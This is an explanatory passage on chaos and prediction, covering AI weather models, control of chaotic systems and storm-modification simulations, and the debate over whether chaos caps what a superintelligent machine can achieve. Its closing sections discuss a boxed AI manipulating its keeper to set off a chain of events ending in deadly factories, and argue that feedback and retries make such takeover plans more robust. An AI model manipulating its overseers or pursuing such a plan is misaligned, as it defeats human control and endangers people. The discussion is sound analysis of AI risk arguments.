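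The 21% is a better estimate of how much error comes from the analysis, but it is still uncertain. Both models were trained on ERA5 and may share its faults, and the referee's test of each change also relied on the weather that followed. The practical gain would also be modest. If a tenfold reduction in error extends the forecast range by up to five days, as Zhang and colleagues found, a 21% reduction would extend it by about half a day.

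Vonich and Hakim now say these results make their earlier conclusion less certain, because they cannot tell where meaningful correction ends and overfitting begins. The original experiment still shows that GraphCast can stay close to the real large-scale weather for about a month from a suitable starting state. This does not contradict the two-week limit, which concerns starting states that a forecaster could identify in advance.

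### The missing butterfly effect

AI models may also be a poor guide to how far ahead the atmosphere can be predicted, because some lack the butterfly effect. Selz and Craig found this for Pangu-Weather in 2023 and for AI models of several other designs in 2026. These models are still chaotic, but tiny differences in the starting state grow no faster than moderate ones.

In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how far apart the winds drifted in forecasts with slightly different starts, using both ICON, a physical weather model, and AI models. In ICON, very small initial differences grew by orders of magnitude within a day or two and began to catch up with larger ones. In the AI models, small differences grew steadily at the same rate as larger ones. An experiment that used only an AI model would therefore greatly overestimate how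 much forecasts could gain from better measurements.

Hassanzadeh and colleagues (August 2026) trace the missing effect to the training data. ERA5 does not include small eddies, and most AI models use it in steps of 6 to 24 hours, which also leaves out fast changes. The researchers tested this explanation with Lorenz 96, a system of equations with 8 slow variables representing large-scale weather and 256 fast ones representing small-scale processes. They trained networks of the same design on different parts of its output.

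Networks that received only the slow variables at long intervals behaved like AI weather models. They predicted the slow variables well but had no butterfly effect, and their errors grew about eight times more slowly than errors in the real equations. Networks that received all the variables at every time step reproduced the rapid error growth, but their forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse. Without the fast variables, networks mostly kept the slow error growth even at the shortest time step.

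This helps explain why AI forecasts are so accurate. Part of the effect of small eddies on large ones is regular, and a network can learn that part from the large eddies alone. A physical model with a fine grid simulates the small eddies individually and gets their positions wrong, which introduces errors that grow quickly. A network trained on coarse data includes the average effect of the small eddies without these errors. But small eddies still disturb the real weather, so leaving them out of a model doesn't make the atmosphere more predictable.

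Hassanzadeh and colleagues also trained networks to run backwards and work out earlier weather from later weather. A network trained on ERA5 did this with skill for 6.5 days, compared with 9.1 days for the same design running forwards. Physical equations fail almost at once when a computer runs them backwards, because friction then magnifies small differences instead of smoothing them out, fastest at the smallest scales. The network can avoid this, which is further evidence that it has learned a smoother system than the atmosphere.

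They then tested Pangu-Weather itself, without retraining it. Forecasts made entirely with the 24-hour network stayed skillful for 9.3 days. Those made with the 1-hour network stayed skillful for only 2.0 days, but small differences now grew much faster than large ones, first in small eddies and then in larger ones, roughly as in ICON.

Physical models have skill for about 10 days, so the fall from 9.3 to 2.0 days does not measure the atmosphere's horizon. Some of the fall may be unrelated to the butterfly effect, because each step adds some error of the network's own, and a nine-day forecast takes 9 steps with the 24-hour network and 216 with the 1-hour network. Hassanzadeh and colleagues call the rapid growth only "butterfly-like". The 1-hour network produced too much variation at the smallest scales, and the differences did not always grow fastest where it was raining, whereas in physical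 models they do. Lorenz 96 provides cleaner evidence for their explanation, because there they could add the missing variables while keeping the network's design and time step the same.

These results fit the doubts about the 30-day forecasts. Vonich and Hakim also found no rapid early growth in GraphCast. They suggested that this might not be a fault if small eddies have little effect on large ones in the atmosphere. But GraphCast's training data would have removed the rapid growth even if the atmosphere has it, so its absence from GraphCast is not evidence about the atmosphere.

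### Models that produce many possible forecasts

Newer AI models use random numbers to generate an ensemble of different forecasts from a single starting state. Their developers train them to give the ensemble a realistic spread, so we might expect them to represent the growth of errors better. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, September 2026) compared four of these models (GenCast, FourCastNet 3, AIFS-ENS and NeuralGCM-ENS) with ECMWF's physical ensemble. NeuralGCM-ENS is a hybrid that uses physical equations for the large-scale flow and a neural network for smaller processes. Each model produced 50 five-day forecasts starting from 26 June 2021, when there were many thunderstorms over North America.

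In all four models, the differences between forecasts spread from smaller to larger scales, as Lorenz's argument requires. They also grew at a realistic rate at wavelengths of 4,000 km and more. But Chen and colleagues conclude that the models have difficulty reproducing the rapid early growth at small scales.

The evidence for that last point is limited, partly because the test covered only one starting date. At a wavelength of 400 km, the physical ensemble and three of the AI models started with nearly the maximum possible spread, so their spread could not grow rapidly. Only NeuralGCM-ENS started with much less, and its spread did not grow as it should have. This may be because its developers excluded the smallest scales from part of its training and filter them out for stability.

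Chen and colleagues found a clearer fault in how energy moves between scales. In the physical ensemble, small eddies lost energy as the forecast progressed. NeuralGCM-ENS partly reproduced this loss, but in GenCast and AIFS-ENS the small eddies gained energy instead. All of these findings show that a model can make accurate forecasts without reproducing the process that is supposed to limit them. Because they concern the models, they do not change the estimate of how far ahead the atmosphere can be predicted.

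If a model's ensemble spreads too slowly, its forecasts agree with each other for too long, which can make people who rely on them too certain of the outcome. Developers can partly compensate by training the spread to match past forecast errors, as they did for these four models, but the match is hardest to check for the rare extremes that matter most.

### What a better forecaster could gain

The most promising way to improve single forecasts is still to start from a more accurate state. Reducing today's error in that state to a tenth, with a nearly perfect model, would extend the horizon from about 10 days to about 15. By Lorenz's argument, further improvements would add less and less, and a more intelligent forecaster could not avoid this, because the observations lack the information about small eddies that it would need.

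Forecasters can predict further ahead when they predict something less specific. Averaging an ensemble removes details on which its members disagree, and Buizza and Leutbecher found that ensemble forecasts kept some skill for up to about 23 days. Leung and colleagues attribute such gains mainly to averaging over time and to slowly changing parts of the climate system, such as the ocean. A forecaster can predict that next month will probably be warmer than usual without knowing where each storm will be. That forecast won't help someone choose a date for an outdoor wedding, but it is useful to a power company planning its fuel supply.

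## Steering spacecraft and storms with small pushes

In a chaotic system, a small push grows in the same way as a small forecast error. An agent that can measure the system and push it in the right direction at the right time may therefore need very little effort to change what happens later. Physicists have stabilized chaotic systems in the laboratory this way, and NASA used small engine burns and the Moon's gravity to send a spacecraft to a comet. Researchers have steered storms with small pushes only in simulations.

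### Holding a chaotic system at a chosen point

The logistic map is one of the simplest chaotic systems. It calculates each state from the previous one by the rule

x(t+1) = r·x(t)·(1 − x(t)).

With r = 3.9, x wanders irregularly between about 0.095 and 0.975. If x were exactly 1 − 1/r, or about 0.744, it would stay there. But this fixed point is unstable, because each step multiplies a small deviation from it by 2 − r, or −1.9, which reverses the deviation's sign and almost doubles its size.

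Ott, Grebogi and Yorke (1990), in *Controlling Chaos*, showed how to hold a chaotic system at such a point by making small changes to one of its parameters. Their method works as follows on the logistic map, whose parameter is r.

- Find the fixed point and the growth factor near it. An experimenter who does not know the rule can estimate both from recorded data, by looking for times when x almost repeats itself and measuring how quickly it then moves away.
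- Measure what a small change in r does. Near the fixed point, raising r by δ raises the next x by x·(1 − x)·δ, or about 0.19δ.
- Leave r at 3.9 and wait until x happens to come close to 0.744.
- When the deviation e is small enough, choose δ so that the two effects cancel. This requires −1.9e + 0.19δ = 0, so δ is about 10e.
- Measure x again at the next step and repeat the correction.

Suppose x reaches 0.747, which is 0.0034 above the fixed point. The controller raises r to 3.934 for one step, and the next x is 0.7435. If r had stayed at 3.9, the next x would have been 0.7371, almost twice as far from the fixed point as 0.747 was.

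If r may move by at most 0.05, the controller can correct only deviations up to about 0.005, so it has to wait for x to enter a window 0.01 wide. If x spent equal time in all parts of its range, this would take about 90 steps on average, and halving the permitted change in r would double the wait. The controller never changes r by more than 1.3%. To make the fixed point stable by changing r permanently, an engineer would have to reduce it by at least 23%, to below 3, which would also move the fixed point.

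Ott and colleagues tested the method on the Hénon map, a system with two variables. There the state must come close to the fixed point in two directions, so the wait grows faster as the permitted change shrinks. By their formula, halving the permitted change makes the wait about 2.3 times as long. Simulations from 128 random starting states followed this rule, apart from some irregular variation.

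A chaotic system contains infinitely many unstable cycles, and the controller can hold it on whichever one is most useful. For example, the logistic map with r = 3.9 has a cycle that alternates between 0.359 and 0.897. Similar small changes in r could keep x on that cycle, and the controller could later switch back to the fixed point. In a system that has settled into a regular cycle, small parameter changes only shift that cycle slightly. Ott and colleagues therefore suggest that engineers might build chaos into a device that has to do several jobs.

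### What noise does to the method

Suppose random disturbances also push x at every step. Each correction cancels the old deviation and leaves only the latest disturbance. If no disturbance exceeds 0.005, x stays near 0.744 indefinitely. A larger one pushes x out of the window, and the controller has to wait about another 90 steps for x to return. The following table assumes normally distributed disturbances.

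| Typical disturbance (standard deviation) | Average time before control fails | Share of time under control |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00125 | about 16,000 steps | 99% |
| 0.0017 | about 370 steps | 80% |
| 0.0025 | about 22 steps | 20% |

Doubling the disturbances thus makes an almost perfect controller fail most of the time. In Ott and colleagues' simulations, the state also stayed near the fixed point except for occasional bursts of chaotic motion, which were rarer when the noise was weaker.

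Measurement noise can also push the system out of the control window. If a reading is too high by n, the controller makes the wrong correction and leaves a deviation of 1.9n. The next reading adds its own error, so the system is guaranteed to stay in the window only if every reading is accurate to within about 0.0017.

Some systems change so fast that a controller cannot measure, calculate and act within one cycle. In *History-dependent control of unstable periodic orbits*, Alsing, Gavrielides and Kovanis (1994) solve this by calculating each correction one or more cycles ahead. But as with balancing a stick, predicting across a delay magnifies errors. On the logistic map, predicting one step ahead raises the deviation left by a reading error of size n from 1.9n to 3.6n.

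### Laboratory tests

In *Controlling a Chaotic System*, Singer, Wang and Bau (1991) applied feedback to a real fluid in a thermal convection loop, a closed ring of liquid that is warmer at the bottom than at the top. The liquid circulates because the warm part rises, and with enough heating the flow becomes chaotic. Feedback that used little energy made the flow smooth again.

A controller can use small pushes to bring a chaotic system to a target state sooner than the system would reach it by itself. On the logistic map, small differences grow about 1.6-fold per step on average. Changing r by up to 0.05 in either direction lets the controller choose among next states that cover only about 1.5% of the range of x, but after eight more steps the reachable states cover almost the entire range. A controller that calculates ahead could therefore bring x into the window in about ten steps instead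 of 90. *Using the sensitive dependence of chaos (the "butterfly effect") to direct trajectories* (Shinbrot, Ditto and colleagues, 1992) reported the first experiment that used sensitivity in this way to steer a chaotic system quickly to a chosen state.

### How ISEE-3 reached a comet

In 1978, NASA launched ISEE-3, a spacecraft that monitored the solar wind from an orbit around a point between the Earth and the Sun. When its main mission ended in 1981, scientists proposed sending it to the comet Giacobini-Zinner, but it carried too little propellant to fly there directly. Robert Farquhar, the flight director, found a route that passed the Moon five times. According to NASA, the spacecraft left its old orbit in June 1982, the agency approved the comet plan that August, and the spacecraft made its last lunar flyby on 22 December 1983, about 120 km above the surface.

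A close flyby greatly magnifies small differences in a spacecraft's path. Suppose a spacecraft approaches the Moon at 1 km/s and passes 120 km above the surface. If we ignore the pull of the Earth and the Sun, the Moon's gravity turns its path by about 93 degrees. A sideways push of about 6 mm/s a month before the flyby would make the spacecraft pass 10 km higher, and its path would then turn by 0.18 degrees less. That changes its velocity after the flyby by about 3 m/s, roughly 500 times the original push, and its position a month later by about 8,000 km.

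It magnifies an accidental error of 6 mm/s just as much, so a route with five flybys works only if the flight team keeps measuring the path and correcting it. HyperPhysics' *Comet Giacobini-Zinner* reports 37 engine manoeuvres, and eoPortal describes those between the flybys as small. The spacecraft became the first to visit a comet when it flew through Giacobini-Zinner's tail on 11 September 1985, the date given beforehand in *The International Cometary Explorer (ICE) Mission to Comet Giacobini-Zinner (G/Z)* by Brandt, Farquhar and colleagues.

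The spacecraft needed so little fuel partly because the Moon gave it energy, as a planet does when a probe swings past it, and partly because its motion was so sensitive that small burns could send it along very different routes. Spaceflight suits this kind of control well because few disturbances act on a spacecraft, engineers know the equations of its motion accurately, and they have weeks to plan each burn.

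### Controlling a simulated "nature"

The atmosphere is harder to steer, because nobody knows its state exactly or can calculate its future for long. Many early simulations of weather control avoided this problem by running a weather model twice, with and without an intervention, and treating the run without it as the true future. The controller therefore had information about the weather well beyond the range of any real forecast.

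In *Control simulation experiment with Lorenz's butterfly attractor*, Miyoshi and Sun (2022) designed a stricter test. One simulation represented nature. The controller received only noisy observations of it, made its own forecasts and could add small pushes to it. They used Lorenz's three-equation model, whose state traces a butterfly shape, looping around one wing and switching to the other at irregular times. The controller had to keep the state on one wing.

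- Every eight time steps, the controller uses new observations to update three estimates of the current state.
- It runs a forecast from each estimate. The most successful forecasts covered about four loops, or 300 steps.
- If any of the three forecasts switches wings, the controller compares it with a forecast that does not. The difference between them gives the direction of the push.
- It adds a push of fixed size to nature at each of the next seven steps, then observes again.

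Miyoshi and Sun made 40 runs for each setting and counted a run as successful if nature stayed on one wing for all 8,000 steps, or about 107 loops. The table gives some of the results for forecasts of four loops.

| Size of each push | Success when observing all three variables | Success when observing only one (x) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 5% | 0% |
| 0.03 | 98% | 100% |
| 0.05 | 98% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 83% | 100% |
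| 0.3 | 73% | 95% |
| 0.5 | 53% | 90% |

A push of 0.05 is only about 5% of the distance the uncontrolled state moves in one step. Larger pushes worked less well. At 0.5, each push was larger than the state's own movement, and pushes made after false alarms started to do harm. With small pushes, false alarms were harmless, and even pushes that failed to prevent a predicted switch helped later ones succeed.

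The controller did better when it observed only x, although its estimates of the state were almost three times less accurate. This may be because the three forecasts differed more from each other, so at least one gave an early warning. Forecast length mattered more than this loss of accuracy. The controller rarely succeeded with forecasts shorter than two and a half loops.

Later experiments used systems that resemble the weather a little more. Sun, Miyoshi and Richard (2023), in *Control simulation experiments of extreme events with the Lorenz-96 model*, prevented extreme values in a model with 40 variables, using partial observations that contained errors. Sawada (2024), in *Quest for an efficient mathematical and computational method to explore optimal extreme weather modification*, used the same model with half the variables observed. His controller could prevent extremes with small pushes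 in a few places, and it acted only when its forecast for one day ahead in model time showed a value that occurs about 0.1% of the time. Liu, Huang and Lall (2025), in *Regime identification and control of extremes in the non-autonomous Lorenz model*, used a simpler weather model with seasons and random disturbances. They triggered the controller either when small differences were growing unusually fast or when a statistical model predicted a dangerous state, and the two warnings tended to come at the same times.

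A controller can also remove extreme events without suppressing chaos. Farazmand and Sapsis (2019), in *Closed-loop adaptive control of extreme events in a turbulent flow*, simulated a two-dimensional fluid that occasionally loses energy in violent bursts. Before a burst, one large wave loses most of its energy to a smaller one. The controller monitored the large wave and damped the smaller one only when a burst was likely. This removed the bursts and left the ordinary turbulence almost unchanged. When the controller monitored the smaller wave instead, it missed some bursts.

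In Miyoshi and Sun's experiment, the controller's forecasts used exactly the same equations as nature, and nothing else disturbed the system. Real forecasters have neither advantage. ThatsMaths' *Can We Control the Weather?* (2022) concludes that we are still far from being able to deflect a hurricane.

### Weakening a simulated cyclone

Sawada, Minamide and colleagues applied the method to a physical weather model in *Data-driven Exploration of Tropical Cyclone's Controllability* (2025). They simulated an idealised tropical cyclone in an area 2,000 km wide on a 5 km grid. They made 101 versions of the storm with slightly different humidity. One stood in for the real storm, and the other 100 formed the controller's ensemble.

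For 72 hours, the controller observed nature once an hour, updated its ensemble and ran a one-hour forecast. It used the ensemble to find which differences in the current air were associated with higher pressure at the storm's centre an hour later, since higher central pressure means a weaker storm. The controller then changed nature accordingly, but only by removing water vapour from the lowest layer of air within 500 km of the centre.

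Sawada and colleagues varied how many places the controller could change at once. At the densest setting, it dried the air almost everywhere around the storm. At sparser settings, it dried small areas about 250 km from the centre, near the most active thunderstorms. The drier air weakened thunderstorms in the eyewall, the ring of tall clouds around the eye, so they released less heat to drive the storm. The storm weakened at every setting except the sparsest. The denser settings took effect within a day and the sparser ones took longer, but most settings eventually weakened the storm by similar amounts.

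An earlier study of cooling the sea to weaken cyclones concluded that the method would be futile, because it would require cooling on the order of 100,000 square kilometres. Sawada and colleagues estimate that their controller could act on less than 1,000 square kilometres at a time, because it moves to wherever drying the air has the most effect.

The pushes were still large by human standards, removing about half a gram of water vapour per kilogram of air from a layer 500 metres deep. Over 1,000 square kilometres, this is about 300,000 tonnes of water. Sawada and colleagues compare it to cutting evaporation from the sea by 25–50%. Thin films on water have reduced evaporation by up to 50% in ideal conditions, but nobody knows how well they would work on a stormy ocean or how else they might affect it. A crew would also have to keep moving the treatment to new places.

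The controller also had unrealistically good information. It measured wind, temperature and humidity at every second grid point, with errors of only 0.1 m/s, 0.1 °C and 0.01 grams per kilogram, and its forecasts used the same model that represented nature. Sawada and colleagues say they did not set out to show that cyclones are controllable, and they leave the method's success rate to later work. It is also unclear how much the controller relied on chaos. It applied strong pushes for three days, and less moisture weakens a cyclone for well-understood reasons even if small differences do not grow.

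### Less rain in an AI forecast

AI weather models can also search for small pushes that would change the weather, and much faster than physical models can. *Convex Optimization of Initial Perturbations toward Quantitative Weather Control* (Ohtsuka, Okazaki and colleagues, 2024) used a physical model to find a change to the starting state that would reduce rainfall from a simulated cloud by 10%. The method first required running the simulation 3,880 times, once for each grid point, which took four hours even for a small two-dimensional cloud. The result came close to the target, but the method assumes that effects are proportional to pushes, so it works only for small pushes and short times.

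Ueyama, Kawamoto and Kera (2026), in *Guided Diffusion Sampling for Precipitation Forecast Interventions*, used the forecasting model GenCast to find small pushes that would reduce rain. GenCast forecasts by refining random noise step by step into a plausible state of the atmosphere. During most of these steps, the researchers also shifted the result slightly towards a state that would bring less rain to a chosen area 12 hours later. They treated the difference between the shifted forecast and the ordinary one as the push. GenCast needed about eight seconds per case.

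They tested this on 219 cases of extreme rain around the world in 2022. Depending on the strength of the push, GenCast predicted 31–85% less rain in the target area. In the examples they show, some of the rain moved to neighbouring areas, which is physically plausible but would be a serious problem for the people who live there.

These are changes in a forecast, and GenCast may predict the atmosphere's response incorrectly. Ueyama and colleagues compared their method with one designed to fool AI models, which made 95% of the rain disappear, in some cases without moving it elsewhere. They also tested their own pushes in GraphCast, where forecast rainfall decreased clearly in examples from India and Brazil and partly in one from Japan. This is some evidence that the pushes do not merely exploit a fault in GenCast, but both networks were trained on reconstructions of past weather and may share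 faults. The researchers have not yet tested the pushes in a physical model, where the pushes might quickly die away.

Ueyama and colleagues also disagree with Sawada and colleagues' cyclone study about which pushes are feasible. They changed only temperature and wind, because they think nobody could dry the air over an ocean that constantly replaces the moisture. Sawada and colleagues' method depends on reducing that supply. Neither group has a device that can make the changes it calculates.

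### Why Project Stormfury was inconclusive

People have also tried to weaken real storms. On 16 September 1961, a crew seeded the eyewall clouds of Hurricane Esther with silver iodide, and a second aircraft then measured less kinetic energy nearby. This led to the American Project Stormfury, which ran from 1962 to 1981. Its scientists hoped that seeding would stimulate thunderstorms outside the eyewall and so reduce the strongest winds. According to Sawada and colleagues, the project never confirmed a robust effect.

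Hurricane seeding is hard to test because nobody can run the same storm twice, with and without seeding. Hurricanes often weaken by themselves, so one storm that weakens after seeding proves little. Suppose seeding reduces the wind by half as much as storms typically differ in how they change on their own. A standard rule of thumb is that researchers would then need about 64 seeded storms and 64 unseeded ones to have a good chance of detecting the effect. In a simulation, one comparison is enough because the same storm can be run both ways.

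Ohtsuka and colleagues wrote in 2024 that no study had yet succeeded in controlling severe weather in the real world. Japan's Moonshot programme, which supported both their work and the cyclone study, aims to make heavy rain less intense by 2050.

### How early and how hard to push

An early push can be smaller because it has more time to grow. If each step multiplies deviations by a, a push made T steps before an event needs to be only 1/a^T as large as the change it produces. But the controller must know which way to push, and its forecast errors grow by the same factor. It therefore has to act within the prediction horizon, which is about ten days for large weather systems and much shorter for a single thunderstorm.

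Disturbances after the push grow too, so the controller has to keep measuring and pushing. As with an aircraft's control surfaces, its strongest push, U, limits what it can correct. The largest disturbance, D, grows to a·D by the next step, and the controller must be able to cancel it, which requires

U ≥ a·D.

If U is any smaller, enough disturbances in the same direction will push the system so far that the actuator can't bring it back even at full strength. If the controller responds k steps late, the condition becomes U ≥ a^(k+1)·D. For a system whose deviations double at every step, the pushes must be at least twice as strong as the disturbances if the response is immediate, and at least 128 times as strong if it comes six steps late.

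The pushes can be smaller than the measurement noise. In Miyoshi and Sun's experiment, pushes of about 3% of the typical observation error were enough to keep the system on one wing of the Lorenz attractor. They were enough because the controller combined many observations and could aim for any point on the wing, so it didn't need to know the state exactly. It also faced no disturbances.

In practice, the actuator adds its own disturbances. A plane that seeds a cloud or a ship that spreads a film on the sea cannot do exactly what the controller calculates, and the errors grow along with the intended push. Sawada removes the smallest pushes from his controller's plans because no real device could make them accurately enough. He writes that even if a butterfly's wings could influence a cyclone, people could not control the effect.

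## Pinball and the dispute over what chaos denies a superintelligent machine

Small pushes can steer a chaotic system only if someone can keep measuring and pushing it. Heninger (2023), writing for AI Impacts, a group that studies how artificial intelligence may develop, considers a pinball that nobody touches after its launch. Each bounce multiplies any error in the estimate of its position about fivefold, and he concludes that nobody, however intelligent, can predict its path for more than 12 bounces. He and a colleague have used chaos to argue that even a superintelligent machine would be little better than people at some tasks. Critics accept most of the mathematics but deny that it limits a machine that can act.

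### Why each bounce multiplies the error

Heninger simplifies pinball to three disks of radius R, arranged in a triangle with a gap of L between any two. The ball moves at constant speed on a flat board without friction and bounces off the disks without losing energy. The player wants to keep the ball among the disks for as long as possible.

Now compare two balls that approach a disk on parallel paths, a tiny distance db apart.

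- If the first ball went straight on, it would pass the disk's centre at a distance b. It hits the disk at an angle θ from the head-on direction, where b = R·sin θ.
- The second ball hits at a slightly different angle. The difference is dθ = db/(R·cos θ).
- Each ball bounces off at the angle at which it arrived, so their directions afterwards differ by 2dθ.
- They travel at least a distance L to the next disk. By then they are at least 2L·dθ apart, which is 2L·db/(R·cos θ). Since cos θ is never more than 1, this is at least (2L/R)·db.

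With R = 2 cm and L = 5 cm, the error grows at least fivefold per bounce. After 12 bounces it has grown by a factor of at least 5¹², or about 2.4 × 10⁸. An initial error of 10⁻¹⁰ m, roughly the diameter of an atom, has then become at least 2.4 cm. This is more than the radius of a disk, so if one ball hits a disk in the centre, the other misses it. One more bounce would bring the error to at least 12 cm, three times the width of a disk.

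As the horizon formula implies, measuring the ball ten times more accurately adds only 1.4 bounces.

| Error in the ball's starting position | Bounces until the error reaches 2 cm |
|---|---|
| 0.1 mm | 3.3 |
| 1 micrometre | 6.2 |
| 1 nanometre | 10.4 |
| 0.1 nanometres (an atom) | 11.9 |

Heninger thinks a superintelligence might predict where the ball will be after 8 bounces better than people can, if it designed better cameras or more precisely made balls and boards. To predict that far, it would need to know the ball's starting position to within about 50 nanometres.

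The same figures apply to someone who only launches the ball. To keep it among the disks for 12 bounces, the player must choose a starting position to within about an atom's width. A careless launch could last that long only by luck.

### Where the number 12 comes from

For the ball that Heninger describes, fivefold growth is an underestimate. His calculation leaves out the distance that already separated the two balls when they hit the disk, and the difference in direction left over from earlier bounces. For a ball that bounces straight back and forth between two disks, including both gives a growth factor a that satisfies

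a + 1/a = 2 + 2L/R.

With his values, a is about 6.9, and an atom-sized error reaches the radius of a disk after 10 bounces instead of 12.

He also treats the ball as a point. A standard pinball is about 2.7 cm wide, so its centre is still 1.35 cm from a disk's edge when the ball bounces. The centre moves like a point among disks with a radius of 3.35 cm and gaps of 2.3 cm. Accounting for the ball's width lowers the growth factor for the back-and-forth motion to about 3.0, so an atom-sized error takes about 18 bounces to become as large as the enlarged disks' radius.

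The atom-sized starting error needs more justification. Heninger writes that nobody can set the ball's position more precisely than this, even in principle, because of Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, under which the more exactly an object's position is fixed, the less certain its velocity becomes. But the effect is much weaker for heavy objects. Suppose an 80-gram ball moves at 1 m/s and reaches the next disk after 0.05 seconds. With the best compromise between the uncertainties in position and velocity, the error at that disk is about 8 × 10⁻¹⁸ m, roughly ten million times smaller than an atom. If the error grows fivefold with each bounce, it would take about 22 bounces to reach 2 cm. It could take even more if the launch put more of the uncertainty into the combination of position and direction that bounces shrink.

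Heat is a better reason for a figure near 12 bounces. At room temperature, random thermal motion gives the ball a sideways speed of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ m/s, which shifts it by about a tenth of an atom's width before the first disk. That error grows to 2 cm after about 13 bounces. Every disk also vibrates slightly, and air molecules strike the ball throughout its flight. An experimenter could reduce these effects by cooling the machine and pumping out the air, so they are not strictly fundamental, but quantum uncertainty would remain.

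A quantum calculation would not extend the forecast. In an appendix, Heninger explains that the ball's wave function, which gives the probability of finding it at each place, spreads at the same rate as errors do in classical mechanics. It soon covers the whole machine, and no one can then calculate where an observer will find the ball. He says that people familiar with chaos theory consider the equal rates obvious, but that he had difficulty finding a source that proves them.

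The exact number of bounces therefore depends on the details, but some small number limits every forecaster. Three conditions are responsible:

- The shape of the board fixes the growth factor.
- The starting error cannot be zero.
- Nobody measures or pushes the ball after the launch.

No amount of intelligence changes the first two. The last is a rule of Heninger's game, and most of the dispute is about what happens without that rule.

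Heninger also argues that if the simplified game is unpredictable, a real machine must be too, because the real machine is more complicated. This is plausible for a ball among the disks but not for the whole machine. A ramp guides balls that enter on slightly different paths to the same exit, so it reduces errors instead of multiplying them.

### The argument for ceilings

Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, apply the idea to machines far more intelligent than people. They define a superintelligence as a machine with arbitrarily high cognitive ability, or arbitrarily large computing power and memory, that must still obey the laws of physics. Any limit on such a machine therefore also applies to less capable ones.

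AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) questions the assumption that a superintelligence could vastly outperform people at almost everything. Headroom, the paper's term for the room for improvement above human ability, can be small because a task is so easy that people already do it almost perfectly, or so hard that nobody can ever do it well. The paper uses three games as examples. Most people learn as children how to force a draw at tic-tac-toe. Chess had plenty of headroom, and computers have played better than the best human since 1997. In pinball, nobody can plan the next move if the ball will bounce more than a few times before it returns to the flippers, the bats with which the player hits it.

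Heninger and Johnson present chaos as an answer to the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, who in 1814 imagined an intelligence that could calculate the entire future because it knew every force and the position of every object. They reply that even if exact knowledge of the present would allow exact prediction, approximate knowledge allows approximate prediction only for a limited time. Some uncertainty always remains because instruments have finite precision, calculations contain rounding errors, outside forces act on the system, and heat and quantum effects disturb it, and chaos amplifies the uncertainty from every source. They conclude that chaotic systems offer diminishing returns to intelligence.

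They say that intelligence is still useful when a system is chaotic, and that many tasks undoubtedly still have ample room for improvement. A superintelligence could be better than people at predicting a chaotic system's statistics, such as how often each state occurs. But the statistics may themselves change unpredictably, or the system may settle into one of several kinds of behaviour depending on how it started. Even then there may be patterns, and a superintelligence might find some that people have missed.

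Better measurements do bring "diminishing returns", but the extra forecast time can still be valuable. A forecaster who can see 10 bounces ahead instead of 3 has a large advantage in a game decided by the sixth bounce. Heninger and Johnson also overstate the weather example. They say that simulations become worse than historical averages after about 10 days, but averaged forecasts keep some skill for longer.

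### A player who can touch the ball

Critics object mainly to Heninger's claim in the pinball essay that someone who cannot predict what will happen cannot plan a strategy that works consistently. They reply that the calculation shows only that an untouched ball is unpredictable and doesn't show how well a player can do. They point out that the conclusion would be the same if the limit were 13 bounces or 1,200, which suggests that the number has no bearing on skill.

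To make the objection concrete, suppose a feedback system uses a camera to locate the ball to within 0.1 mm at every bounce, and magnets under the board to push it. An error of 0.1 mm would grow to 0.5 mm by the next disk. If the ball moves at 1 m/s, correcting this takes a sideways push of 1 cm/s, only 1% of the ball's speed. The camera's next reading is again wrong by up to 0.1 mm, but each error grows for only one bounce before it is corrected. The system can keep the ball bouncing between the disks for as long as the equipment works. By the data-rate theorem, the controller needs only about 2.3 bits of information per bounce.

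The controller has to be fast. A person who reacts after a quarter of a second would be five bounces late, and by then the error of 0.1 mm would have grown to 31 cm. A machine that reacts within 20 milliseconds can act before the next bounce. Critics make the more general point that fast control can make up for poor predictions and weak pushes. They mention that fast control systems that are not especially intelligent can confine the hot gas in experimental fusion reactors, even though the gas is extremely chaotic. Another of their examples is a robot hand that wins at rock-paper-scissors without having to predict the opponent's choice, because a high-speed camera lets it see the move as it forms.

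Heninger anticipates part of the objection by asking why some people are much better at pinball than others. He explains that professional players catch the ball with the flippers and aim it at a ramp that scores many points and returns it to them. They avoid the parts of the board where the ball's motion is chaotic. He calls the result a pretty boring game, and guesses that designers make some ramps release extra balls to bring the chaos back.

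Heninger's critics think this concedes the main point. If skilled players can score as much as they like by staying away from the disks, unpredictability among the disks does not cap their scores. One critic claims that professionals can keep playing for days without losing a ball and are limited mainly by fatigue. The critic cites no record of an actual game, but the argument doesn't depend on that claim. Heninger's own description refutes the general statement that a player who cannot predict cannot perform consistently well, and so does the example of balancing a stick.

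Critics also point out that sensitivity makes a system easier to steer, as experiments on the control of chaos have shown. Others answer that this works only while the controller stays connected to the system, and that an opponent with its own feedback can cancel small pushes before they grow. Both points are correct, and together they mean that the limit that chaos sets on an agent applies only when the agent has to act once and then wait, or when something opposes every correction.

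The rules of a game may also exclude actions that are available in the world. Someone who cared only about the score could hold the ball with a magnet, open the back of the machine and change its settings, or hire an expert to play. Chaos among the disks would not affect any of these plans.

### Plans that do not need the forecast

A capable planner would also try not to depend on unpredictable events. In an example from critics, one action leads into an environment that nobody can predict even a step ahead, and another reliably gives the highest possible reward. An agent that learns from experience will settle on the reliable action and never needs to understand the chaotic environment. People deal with the weather in a similar way, by building roofs and carrying umbrellas, which work without a forecast for a particular day.

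This reply is weaker against the kind of story about superintelligent machines that AI Impacts uses as its example. A machine locked in a box can only talk to its keeper. It says something that makes the keeper use a slightly different tone of voice with the next person he meets, which starts a chain of events that ends with factories able to kill everyone. AI Impacts considers such a plan ridiculous because some event in the chain will depend on something chaotic. This objection is convincing if the machine must foresee the entire chain from inside the box. The machine also cannot correct the plan once the keeper leaves the room.

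Feedback makes a plan much less fragile. Suppose a plan has ten steps, and each attempt at a step has an independent 80% chance of success. If a single failure ruins the plan, it works about 11% of the time. If the planner can notice failures and try each step up to three times, the plan works about 92% of the time, even though the planner's forecasts are no better.

Some goals depend on the event that is hard to predict. A person who has bet on whether it will rain in Paris on a particular afternoon three months from now cannot choose a plan that works whatever the weather. The same is true of a machine that people use only to answer questions about such events. Limits on prediction therefore matter most for a machine whose task is prediction. A machine that gives advice is less restricted, because its users can ask it for plans that would work in any weather.

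### Limits that apply to everyone

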